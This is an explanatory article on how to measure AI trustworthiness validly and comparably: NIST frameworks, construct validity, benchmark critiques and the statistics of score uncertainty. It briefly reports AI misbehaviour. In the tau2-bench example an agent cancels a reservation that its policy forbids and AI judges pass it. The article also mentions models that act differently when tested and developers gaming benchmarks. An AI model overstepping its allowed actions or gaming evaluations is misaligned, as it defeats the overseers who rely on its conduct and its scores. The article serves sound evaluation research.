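# Measuring the trustworthiness of AI systems: metrics that are valid and stay comparable across systems and versions

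## What it means to measure whether an AI system can be trusted

Measuring the trustworthiness of an AI system means turning observations of it, such as its answers to a fixed set of questions, into numbers or grades that help someone decide whether to depend on it. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body that the US Congress created in 2018, asked the US government to take on this work. Its members unanimously approved their final report and submitted it to Congress and the president on 1 March 2021, as Datanami reported in *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021).

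In *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, the seventh chapter of its report, NSCAI asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement standards, to provide standards, performance metrics and tools, and to update them regularly. The tools were to support confidence in AI models, data, training environments (the tasks, simulated surroundings and grading in which a model learns by trial and reward) and "predicted outcomes". "Predicted outcomes" could mean the system's own predictions or a forecast of what will happen once people use the system. The second meaning matters more to an official deciding whether to field the system.

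Agencies already had procedures for checking a system before they relied on it, which the US government calls test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). The commissioners made the request because they judged that procedures built for older systems could not show that an AI system would perform as intended, particularly when it interacts with people and other systems. Agencies therefore lacked common metrics of trustworthiness. The commissioners added that AI systems are often brittle near the limits of their competence, and that those limits are hard to locate in advance. For example, an image classifier may be right 95 times in 100 on clear photographs, but an agency can infer little from that about its accuracy on photographs taken in fog.

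The term "justified confidence" comes from ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, an international standard on assurance for systems and software, which defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence". In the passages that NSCAI quotes, people need such grounds before they depend on a system, and stronger grounds the more they depend on it. So the standard sets no universal pass mark. The same test result might justify letting a chatbot sort a hospital's mail but fall far short of justifying its use for prescriptions.

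### Trust and trustworthiness

Trustworthiness is a property of a system, whereas trust is an attitude its users hold toward it. People may place a great deal of trust in a fluent chatbot that gives bad medical advice, and very little in a dependable one with a clumsy interface. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021), a draft plan for its work in this field, also distinguishes trust that a system justifies from trust that people merely give it, and calls the latter "user trust".

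Not everyone uses the word that way. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a review of work from two AI ethics conferences, points out that researchers have used "trustworthiness" to mean both an objective attribute of the trusted party and other people's perception of it. Readers of a trustworthiness score need to know which of these it measures. A survey of how much customers rely on a chatbot measures their trust, which can rise while the chatbot gets worse. The commissioners also warned that people over-trust machines in some settings and under-trust them in others, which is a reason to measure the system without relying on its users' opinions.

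### The seven characteristics

Trustworthiness has parts, and their weight depends on the setting. For that reason among others, NIST did not believe in 2021 that anyone could develop a single meaningful metric for all of AI. Two years later it settled on a list of parts in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The framework's chapter on the subject, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), describes seven characteristics:

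- Valid and reliable: the system meets the requirements of its intended use, and goes on doing so without failure for a given time under given conditions.
- Safe: under defined conditions it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- Secure and resilient: it resists attack, withstands unexpected events, and fails gracefully when it must fail.
- Accountable and transparent: people who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs, and someone answers for the results.
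- Explainable and interpretable: people can learn how the system reached an output and what that output means for them.
- Privacy-enhanced: its design protects people's anonymity, confidentiality and control over information about themselves.
- Fair, with harmful bias managed: its developers and operators look for discrimination and reduce it, whether it stems from data, institutions or human judgement.

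NIST calls being valid and reliable a necessary condition of trustworthiness and draws it as the base on which the other characteristics rest. It reasons that systems that are inaccurate, unreliable or generalise poorly beyond their training create and increase risk. The other characteristics are worth having in a system that does its job, but they don't make up for failing at it. A program that recommended drug doses at random would do well on fairness and privacy, because it would treat all patients alike and store nothing about them, but no doctor should use it.

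The base characteristic, "valid and reliable", itself has several parts. NIST also discusses accuracy (how close results are to true or accepted values) and robustness (the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances) under this heading, and notes that the two can conflict. NIST's 2021 plan had listed accuracy, robustness and reliability as separate components and left out accountability. How to divide trustworthiness into parts is therefore a choice, and NIST changed its own division within two years.

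A list of characteristics does not provide metrics for them. NIST acknowledged in the 2023 framework that no consensus existed on robust and verifiable ways to measure risk and trustworthiness, and it left the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement. It also cautioned that failing to measure a risk does not show that the risk is high or low. The companion guidance, NIST's *Measure*, therefore tells organisations to document any characteristic that they will not or cannot measure, and a scorecard should show these characteristics as unmeasured.

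NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the framework, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment on 9 December. The White House had ordered a revision in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to NIST, the plan told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

"SI" in the new title stands for "Super Intelligence", and only the name has changed. President Trump imposed the term on federal agencies on 29 September 2026 with an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order defines Super Intelligence using the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, and that definition is broad enough to include a spam filter. AI companies usually use "superintelligence"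 to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Federal web pages still mix "artificial intelligence" and "Super Intelligence". NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, long abbreviated CAISI, appears as CAISSI in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a November request for comments on a draft document.

### A thermometer and a chatbot

When a nurse measures a patient's body temperature, the temperature is the construct, the property the measurement is supposed to capture. The metric is the rule that turns an observation into a number, in this case the reading in degrees after a minute under the tongue. NIST loosely defines a metric as a mathematical function from a system's possible outputs to numbers or categories, and separates it from the measurement method, the formally described process for taking the measurement. The method matters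 because the same thermometer gives a lower reading in the armpit than under the tongue.

Construct validity is how well a metric captures the construct it is meant to measure. If a patient has just drunk hot tea, an oral thermometer may measure the temperature of the mouth accurately but will be a poor measure of body temperature. Measurement reliability is how consistent the readings are when the measurement is repeated. Uncertainty is the doubt that remains about the result, which a nurse might express as 38.1 degrees, give or take 0.2. Repeatability is agreement when the same laboratory repeats the same test on the same object, as when the nurse uses the same thermometer on the patient a minute later. Reproducibility is agreement between different laboratories, such as two hospitals with their own staff and instruments. A thermometer that always reads one degree too high has excellent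 repeatability, so taking the temperature again with it will not reveal the error.

Suppose a tax office wants to know whether its chatbot is robust. Robustness is the construct. Testers ask the chatbot 200 questions with no spelling mistakes, and it answers 150 correctly. They then add spelling mistakes to those 150 questions and ask them again, and the chatbot answers 135 correctly. The metric is the share of correct answers that stay correct when the questions are misspelled, and the score is 135/150, or 90 per cent.

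Does the score capture robustness? Only in part. A chatbot that copes with bad spelling may still fail when a taxpayer writes in Spanish or pastes in a ten-page letter. Evaluators have several kinds of evidence for judging such gaps, but the first step is to notice that "robust" and "survives typing errors" are different claims. The uncertainty has a simple minimum. If the 150 questions are a random sample of the questions that people might ask, the standard error of a proportion $p$ from $n$ questions is

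$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{150}} \approx 0.024,$$

and a 95 per cent interval runs from about 85 to 95 per cent. A rival chatbot with a score of 87 per cent on a similar sample may be just as robust.

That calculation accounts only for chance in the choice of questions. Most chatbots also choose their words partly by chance, so the same laboratory may get 88 per cent the next day, which is a matter of repeatability. Reproducibility is poor if a second laboratory gets 81 per cent from the same, unchanged chatbot. This may happen because its harness (the software, prompts, tools and limits through which it tests the model) cuts off long answers, or because its grader (the program or person that marks the answers) requires an exact figure where the first laboratory's grader accepted a rounded one.

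A chatbot test is harder to rely on than a thermometer for two reasons. A manufacturer can check a thermometer in melting ice, whose temperature is known independently, but there is no reference chatbot whose robustness is known to be, say, exactly 90 per cent. A developer who knows the test questions can also train a model on them, whereas a patient cannot rehearse for a temperature reading. NIST's 2023 framework lists gaming and oversimplification among the pitfalls of measurement.

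In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post on CAISI's research blog, Keller, Steed and Bergman observe that many evaluations of AI systems do not specify precisely what was measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid. Their example is a claim about "mathematical reasoning" that rests on accuracy at answering maths problems. They also find that some published results lack error bars, and that many reports compare models without accounting for uncertainty.

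"Reliability" is a confusing term because it can refer to the AI system or to the measurement. System reliability is how dependably the system performs as required, which is the sense in NIST's list of characteristics. Measurement reliability is how consistently a test gives the same result. If a chatbot fails on every tenth request, its system reliability is mediocre, but a test that returns a 10 per cent failure rate every time has high measurement reliability. Keller and colleagues use both senses in a single post, asking for reliable measurement instruments and also discussing a system's "average-case reliability". The two senses are hard to separate when a chatbot answers the same question correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday. The variation in its score is noise in an estimate of average accuracy, but it is a finding about the system for anyone who needs the same answer every day.

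"Valid" also has two meanings. In NIST's framework, a valid system fulfils the requirements of a specific intended use. A valid metric captures the construct it is meant to measure. A system can be valid even when the metric used to test it is not, and vice versa.

### Meaning and stability

To justify confidence, a metric must be both valid and comparable, and it can be either one without the other. A valid metric measures what it is named for, so a score for honesty reflects honesty. With a comparable metric, a difference between two scores reflects a difference between the systems or versions tested, not a change in the measurement.

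Suppose the tax office scores honesty with a program that calculates the percentage of the chatbot's answers containing the words "I am not certain". Every laboratory that runs the program on the same answers gets the same figure, and the program will work unchanged on next year's chatbot. But the figure has almost nothing to do with honesty, because a chatbot that adds the phrase to every answer scores 100 per cent even when its answers contradict the documents it was given.

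Suppose instead that the office hires ten experienced tax advisers. They question the chatbot for a week, compare its statements with the documents it had consulted, and grade its honesty from 1 to 10. Assume they grade well enough that, among chatbots graded in the same year, those with low grades really are the ones that mislead taxpayers. A year later, a different panel puts new questions to the new version and expects more of it because chatbots in general have improved. Both versions get a 7. The office cannot tell whether honesty stayed the same or rose while the grading became stricter. The grades are informative within each year but almost useless for comparing the two versions.

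Validity and comparability are not fully independent, because a score that changes at random from one run to the next cannot measure any property. Short of that extreme, though, evidence that a metric is valid does not show that it stays comparable across systems and versions, or the reverse, so an evaluator has to check both.

Metrics that many agencies share have to stay fixed so that one agency's figure from last year can be compared with another's from this year. Yet NSCAI also wanted NIST to refresh the metrics regularly, because questions become too easy as models improve, and published questions end up in training data, after which a high score may show only that the model has seen the answers. Each time old questions are replaced, the scale can shift. NIST's 2023 framework also warns that the company that develops a system and the organisation that deploys it may use risk metrics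 that do not match, and that measurements early in a system's life may differ from later ones. Two reports on the same product can then give different results even if neither contains an error.

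## How a concept becomes a metric, and how to tell if the metric is valid

A tester has to make a series of choices to turn the word "robust" into a score of 90 per cent, and the score measures robustness only if those choices were good. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argues that computer scientists often overlook such choices because they treat a construct and its measurement as the same thing. One of its examples is COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The program's documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. But arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on what people do, so a program that predicts arrests well may still predict reoffending badly.

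### From a word to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, turned this concern into a framework with four levels, which they adapted from political science:

- The background concept is the full range of meanings that people attach to a word such as "privacy".
- The systematised concept is one explicit definition chosen from that range, including what an observer would have to see for it to apply.
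- The measurement instrument is whatever turns observations into values: test questions, instructions for human annotators, scoring rules and the formula that combines the results.
- The measurements are the values that come out when someone applies the instrument to a particular set of outputs.

They object that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. When a score is disputed, nobody can then tell whether the problem is the definition or the test. The shortcut also excludes people who have a stake in the definition but cannot read the code, such as the patients whose records a system handles.

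Suppose a company wants to show that its assistant, which remembers earlier conversations, does not leak private information. The background concept of leaking is broad. The assistant might recite a stranger's address from its training data, mention a user's illness in a letter to their landlord, or infer a pregnancy from a shopping list and tell an advertiser.

The company has to choose one meaning. If it chooses the recital of training data, it faces further questions, several of which Wallach and colleagues list. Does a match of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) count, or does it take 50? Does a translation count? Should testers consider only text that an attacker could efficiently extract? The company could instead choose disclosure in the wrong setting. Under that definition, an assistant writing something for a user may reveal only those facts about the user that the task requires.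 This is clear enough to test, but it leaves out training data, so an assistant could meet it perfectly and still recite a stranger's address.

CIMemories is an existing instrument for this definition. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), it contains invented user profiles, each with about 100 facts or more, and tasks such as applying for a bank loan. Each fact is labeled "necessary" or "inappropriate" for each task. For the loan application, income is necessary and medical history is inappropriate. The metric is the rate at which a model includes inappropriate facts in what it writes.

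The metric loses more of the concept at this step. The labels come from AI models rather than people, and *PrivacyAlign* (2026) reports problems with their quality. The metric also counts only facts that appear in the text, whereas *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) treats a memory as leaked once it has shaped an output, even if the text doesn't state it. For example, an assistant that remembers a pregnancy might recommend flats near nurseries in a letter that never mentions a baby.

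A model's measured leakage rate depends on which privacy benchmark is used (a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems). *PrivacyAlign* reports that training a small model, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, on privacy judgements reduced its violation rate on CIMemories from 33.4 to 25.4 per cent and its leakage rate on PrivacyLens from 49.3 to 38.3 per cent. Before the training, the model's rates on the two benchmarks differed by about 16 percentage points. A single rate also counts a disclosed diagnosis the same as a disclosed pay rise. An assistant that returned nothing would have a leakage rate of zero, so both benchmarks also measure how helpful the output is.

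Some loss is unavoidable, because no test can cover everything people mean by privacy. But the company can support only a much narrower claim than the one it wanted to make: on these invented profiles and tasks, the model had a 25 per cent rate of revealing facts that another model had labelled inappropriate.

The gap between a concept and its metric can be even wider when the concept has no explicit definition. *Long Context, Less Focus* (2026) presents a privacy benchmark whose multiple-choice questions include how many times a phone number appears in a long text. A model that counts well does well on such questions even if it would give the number to anyone who asked.

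### Four kinds of evidence

Evaluators cannot check a privacy score against the true amount of privacy, so they have to gather indirect evidence that the metric is valid.

Content validity is the extent to which a metric covers the important parts of a concept and nothing else. Testing it relies more on people's judgment than on statistics. Privacy lawyers and users read the definition and the test items and look for gaps, and an engineer checks that the code computes what the definition requires. Wallach and colleagues describe, for example, a test for text that demeans social groups. People with disabilities might object that its list of demeaning patterns doesn't include calling them "inspirational".

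Convergent validity is a metric's agreement with other measures of the same concept. An evaluator might run 40 models through two privacy tests and calculate the rank correlation, which is 1 if both tests put the models in the same order, about 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if the orders are opposite. A low correlation means that at least one of the tests is poor or that the two define privacy differently. A high correlation is some evidence that the tests are valid, but two tests with the same flaw will also agree.

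A metric has discriminant validity if it does not agree closely with measures of different concepts. If AI systems rank almost the same on a privacy test as on a maths test, the privacy test may be measuring general ability.

Predictive validity is the degree to which scores predict a later outcome. The evaluator would record privacy scores before release and compare them with the number of confirmed disclosures afterwards. This evidence is the hardest to get, because outcomes take time to appear and a model that detects it is being tested may behave differently in use.

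### What benchmark papers report

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked for such evidence in papers that introduce benchmarks for language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They searched 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that met the study's criteria.

Of these papers, 78.2 per cent defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8 per cent of the definitions were contested, which implies that only about 41 per cent of the benchmarks rested on a widely agreed definition. Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks. Just over half (53.4 per cent) offered evidence of construct validity, though even an author's argument that the design better reflected what users want could count as evidence. Just over a third (35.2 per cent) compared their benchmark with others for similar concepts,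 and only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The choice of test items can subtly undermine a claim. AIME, an American school maths competition, bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that contestants can handle on paper. Bean and colleagues point out that a high AIME score therefore would not predict performance with larger numbers, which language models found difficult at the time. They judge GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, to be generally valid as a measure of school maths, but are less comfortable with citing it as a measure of logical reasoning.

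The review has three limitations. Two experts coding the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The review also covers few of the benchmarks that companies build for themselves. Finally, a paper that offers no evidence of validity may still describe a valid benchmark, and checking this requires running models on the benchmark and examining their scores.

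### Safety scores that track capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested the discriminant validity of safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing*. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, standardised them, and extracted the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. It accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, so they used it as a capability score. They then calculated its rank correlation with a range of safety benchmarks. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another.

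Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. Scores on ETHICS, a test of everyday moral judgement, had a correlation of 0.82 with capability, and scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, had one of 0.81. A company could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". Other safety properties tended to get worse as models became more capable. Resistance to human-written jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, had a correlation of −0.31 with capability, and resistance to telling users what they want to hear had one of −0.67.

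Their clearest case is calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A common metric is the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and result, where lower is better. If a model is right a fraction $p_c$ of the time when its confidence is $c$, the score for its chosen answers splits into two parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \mathbb{E}\left[(p_c - c)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[p_c(1-p_c)\right].$$

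Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that is always 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time. The first part is zero for both, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24. Across the chat models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.955 with the Brier score but only 0.20 with the square root of the calibration part alone.

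A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. More capable models may repeat fewer misconceptions, which benefits their users whatever the cause. But the score then adds little to the results of a capability test. A low correlation proves even less about the benchmark's value, because random scores would also have a low correlation with capability.

Researchers have since found that safety scores pick up other unintended things besides capability. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks with the same capability label, such as "reasoning", ranked the models in similar orders. But reasoning benchmarks often agreed just as well with knowledge benchmarks, so the two labels may not mark different abilities. By contrast, safety benchmarks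 with the same label, such as "bias" or "refusal", often correlated only weakly with one another, some negatively.

How closely two tests agreed sometimes depended more on their format than on their subject. When Desai and colleagues tried to predict the agreement between two benchmarks, a shared scoring format had twice the weight of a shared concept (0.275 against 0.138). Tests in which an AI model grades free-text answers tended to agree whatever they were supposed to measure. A test of gender bias agreed more with a test of racial bias from the same benchmark than with gender-bias tests from other benchmarks.

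BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for a new model. One of its questions mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it has a sexist bias or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Ren and colleagues had already found part of this problem. Scores on BBQ's questions with enough information to answer had a correlation of 0.77 with capability, while scores on its ambiguous questions had a correlation of −0.37.

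Safety benchmarks can agree weakly even when each is well designed. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that safety depends on values and on the setting, since the same knowledge of chemistry can help a tutor or someone who wants to do harm. Two bias benchmarks may disagree because their designers hold different views of bias, but a buyer still cannot substitute one for the other.

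*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on several safety benchmarks and reached a similar conclusion about agents, AI systems that act through software tools. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B scored best on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, but worst at recognising harmless behaviour on R-Judge, which asks models to judge records of what agents did. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an incompetent agent can earn a high safety score.

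A simpler fault in R-Judge's headline metric, F1, is that it gives no direct credit for recognizing a safe record. F1 combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. If a fraction $\pi$ of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has an F1 of $2\pi/(1+\pi)$. On R-Judge, $\pi$ is 0.527, so this program scores 0.69, which is higher than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested.

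The link between capability and safety also varied with the outcome. Capability had a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. In a larger group of about 40 models, these correlations were −0.16 and 0.34, though both changes could be due to chance. The one good piece of convergent evidence was a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and the separate jailbreak test, after adjusting for capability. With only 19 models, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97.

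### One cancelled reservation, three verdicts

The scoring method can reverse the result even when the tasks and the agent stay the same. In tau2-bench, an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop, with a written policy it must follow and a database it can change. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 of these conversations and scored each in several ways.

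In one example, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that the policy does not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. The built-in scoring fails the agent because the final database differs from the correct one. An AI judge, a language model that reads the transcript, passes the agent. A simple rule check, which compares only whether the task called for a database change and whether one occurred, reports a forbidden change.

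When the judge read the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2 per cent of the time. But it agreed with the built-in scoring on only 56.2 per cent of conversations, and it passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the built-in scoring failed.

To see which method was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 conversations by hand. They judged whether the agent had handled the request correctly, whether it had complied with the policy, and whether it had been right to change the database or leave it alone. The table gives each method's estimated percentage agreement with their final labels. The last row is for a program that passes every conversation.

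| Scoring method | What it uses | Request handled correctly | Policy followed | Right to change or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in scoring | Correct final database | 81.8 | 65.3 | 75.8 |
| AI judge | Transcript | 58.4 | 67.2 | 57.5 |
| AI judge with policy | Transcript and policy | 62.2 | 67.1 | 60.0 |
| Rule check | Whether a change was due and made | 76.6 | 59.5 | 70.8 |
| Always "yes" | Nothing | 56.8 | 68.8 | 55.6 |

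The built-in scoring measured whether the database ended up correct. The rule check measured whether the agent acted when it should have and held back otherwise. It caught all 11 forbidden changes in the sample but missed 25 cases in which the agent made an expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong time. The AI judge seems to have measured whether the conversation looked successful. It passed all 11 forbidden changes, whether or not it was given the policy.

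A stronger judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, still passed six of the 11. When Im gave it the policy, it caught all of them but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations in which the agent had done everything right.

No method beat the always-"yes" program on policy compliance. This may be partly because the concept is hard to apply, as the two annotators also found. Even after they agreed to judge only whether the final state complied with the policy, and to ignore missteps the agent had corrected, they gave the same label only 74 per cent of the time. That is not far above the agreement expected by chance, because both often answered "compliant".

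### The cost of checking

Developers may object that they don't have time for full validation, because new models arrive every few months and validation could take longer than that. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours on H200 chips, which are processors for AI data centres, even though they left out every benchmark that requires human graders. Some checks would be impractical even if new models arrived less often. The strictest way to tell whether a model has memorised a passage is to compare models trained with and without it. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) notes that this means training several extra models for every passage. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) lists feasibility alongside validity as a criterion of good measurement. Developers who give up a weak benchmark may also have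 nothing to replace it with, which *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) gives as one reason such benchmarks survive.

The objection is strong for predictive evidence, which cannot be collected until the outcomes occur, but much weaker for other kinds of evidence. Writing down a definition takes no computing, and the fault in R-Judge's F1 can be shown with a few lines of arithmetic. Im paid about $93 in model fees to generate and judge the 2,160 conversations, although the hand labelling also took people's time. Desai and colleagues have published their data, so the designer of a new benchmark can test some of the same models and see which existing benchmarks the new one agrees with.

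However, checks on only a few models can mislead. Wang and colleagues first found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks among seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation among 18 models was 0.02.

Skipping validation can also waste developers' time. Many privacy studies count a passage as memorised if a model can reproduce it, because that is easy to test. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) re-examined passages that earlier work had reported as memorised and found no sensitive personal information in them. Models trained on different data could reproduce the same strings, so the text was simply predictable. A developer relying on this metric might spend months fixing a privacy problem that the model does not have.

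Wallach and colleagues ask for more evidence when the stakes are high, and for a new check whenever a metric is used in a new setting. A team choosing between two drafts of a chatbot may need only a written definition, a look at the test items and the score of a program that always gives the same answer. A hospital using a privacy score to decide whether to give an assistant access to medical records should have people check the labels and compare the score with what happens in a limited trial. If it cannot wait for the trial, it should at least claim no more than the test measured.

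## How much a score varies when the system stays the same

A test can measure the right thing and still give a different number each time someone runs it. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran LiveMCPBench, a test of how well AI agents use software tools, 23 times with the same model and settings. The scores ranged from 57.9 to 76.8 per cent, which implies a standard deviation of about five points if they followed a bell curve. The scores of two identical agents, each tested once, would then differ by seven points or more about one time in three.

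Collecting more data removes some of this variation but not all of it, so an evaluator needs to know where it comes from.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026) distinguishes two quantities that a benchmark score might estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the exact questions in the benchmark. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions.

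Suppose the tax office tests its chatbot on 200 questions. If taxpayers can only choose from those 200, because they are a fixed list on a help page, the office needs the chatbot's benchmark accuracy, which is its accuracy on that list. If taxpayers can type any question, the 200 are only a sample, and the office needs the chatbot's generalised accuracy, which covers all the questions taxpayers might ask.

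The uncertainty differs too. Suppose the testers ask $n$ questions and give the chatbot $k$ attempts at each. The chatbot has probability $p_i$ of answering question $i$ correctly. The within-question variance, $W$, is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ and measures how inconsistent the chatbot is across attempts at the same question. It is zero if, for each question, the chatbot is either always right or always wrong. The between-question variance, $B$, is the variance of $p_i$ across questions and is large when some questions are easy for the chatbot and others are hard.

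The score is the average over all $nk$ answers. For benchmark accuracy the questions are fixed, so only the chatbot's inconsistency can move the score. A single answer to question $i$ has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$. Averaging over $k$ attempts divides this by $k$, and averaging over $n$ questions divides it by $n$ again:

$$SE_{\text{benchmark}}^2 = \frac{W}{nk}.$$

For generalised accuracy, the testers might have drawn other questions. The average result on a randomly drawn question varies by $B$ because questions differ in difficulty, and by a further $W/k$ because the chatbot is inconsistent. Averaging over $n$ questions gives

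$$SE_{\text{generalised}}^2 = \frac{B + W/k}{n}.$$

With one attempt per question, the second formula reduces to the familiar $p(1-p)/n$, where $p$ is the average accuracy, because $B$ and $W$ add up to $p(1-p)$.

In a hypothetical case with 200 questions and five attempts at each, $B = 0.10$ and $W = 0.08$, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 76 per cent. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.08/1000}$, or 0.9 percentage points, for benchmark accuracy and $\sqrt{(0.10 + 0.016)/200}$, or 2.4 percentage points, for generalised accuracy.

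An easy mistake is to treat the 1,000 answers as answers to 1,000 separate questions. This gives a standard error of 1.3 points, which is too large for benchmark accuracy and too small for generalised accuracy. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this mistake on real data. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with five attempts at each problem under each of two prompts. The mistaken method produced intervals about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

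Extra attempts at each question also add limited precision to an estimate of generalised accuracy. In the invented case, even unlimited attempts would leave a standard error of 2.2 points, because the 200 questions would still be a sample. Zhou and colleagues found that unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 14 per cent for the median model and by 23 per cent at most. On about 80 per cent of the problems, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five, so repeating the problem added little information. However, they used a setting that kept the models' randomness low, and repetition could be more useful with more randomness.

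Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it to zero to remove within-question variance. On a true-or-false test where the model's chances of being right are spread evenly from 0 to 1, $B$ is 1/12 and $W$ is 1/6. At zero temperature the model always gives its likelier answer, so each chance becomes 0 or 1. $W$ falls to zero, but $B$ rises to 1/4. A score based on one attempt per question is as uncertain as before, and further attempts no longer reduce the uncertainty. Testing at zero temperature also measures the model at a setting its users may not choose.

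Generalised accuracy assumes that the questions are a random sample from a larger population, which is rarely true. Zhou and colleagues used the most recent problems on a website, and they call treating these as a random sample an idealisation. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. The 2,500 questions in MGSM, a maths test, are 250 problems in several languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will often fail it in German. When Miller accounted for groups of related questions, the standard error on MGSM rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text, it tripled.

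### Two systems on the same questions

Suppose a second chatbot with the same two variances scores 4 points higher than the first. If the office treats the two scores as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of one score. For benchmark accuracy, this standard error is 1.3 points, which gives a 95 per cent interval for the difference of about 1.5 to 6.5 points. For generalised accuracy, it is 3.4 points, which gives an interval of about −2.7 to 10.7 points. The office can conclude that the second chatbot is better on these 200 questions, but not that it is better at answering taxpayers' questions in general.

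This calculation wastes information, because both chatbots answered the same questions. If the sample happens to contain many hard questions, both scores drop and the difference between them changes less. A paired analysis takes the difference on each question first and then averages:

$$SE_{\text{paired}}^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_{A,i} - p_{B,i}) + (W_A + W_B)/k}{n}.$$

The first term is small when the same questions are hard for both chatbots. If their chances of success on each question have a correlation of 0.8, the term is 0.04, and the standard error of the difference falls from 3.4 to 1.9 points. The 4-point gap is then just large enough to be clear. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 2.6 points, and the gap is not clear. Pairing does not reduce the standard error for benchmark accuracy, because the choice of questions adds no uncertainty there.

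The table gives standard errors, in points, for different numbers of attempts in the invented case. The paired column assumes a correlation of 0.8.

| Attempts per question | One score, benchmark accuracy | One score, generalised accuracy | Difference, generalised, unpaired | Difference, generalised, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
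| Unlimited | 0 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.4 |

Repetition helps much more in the paired column than in the unpaired one. Pairing removes most of the between-question variance, and most of what remains comes from the chatbots' inconsistency, which repetition reduces. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found the same pattern in millions of results from real models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired test with one attempt per problem can separate two models with accuracy near 50 per cent only if they are at least about 12 points apart. Pairing or repetition alone reduces this gap to about 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

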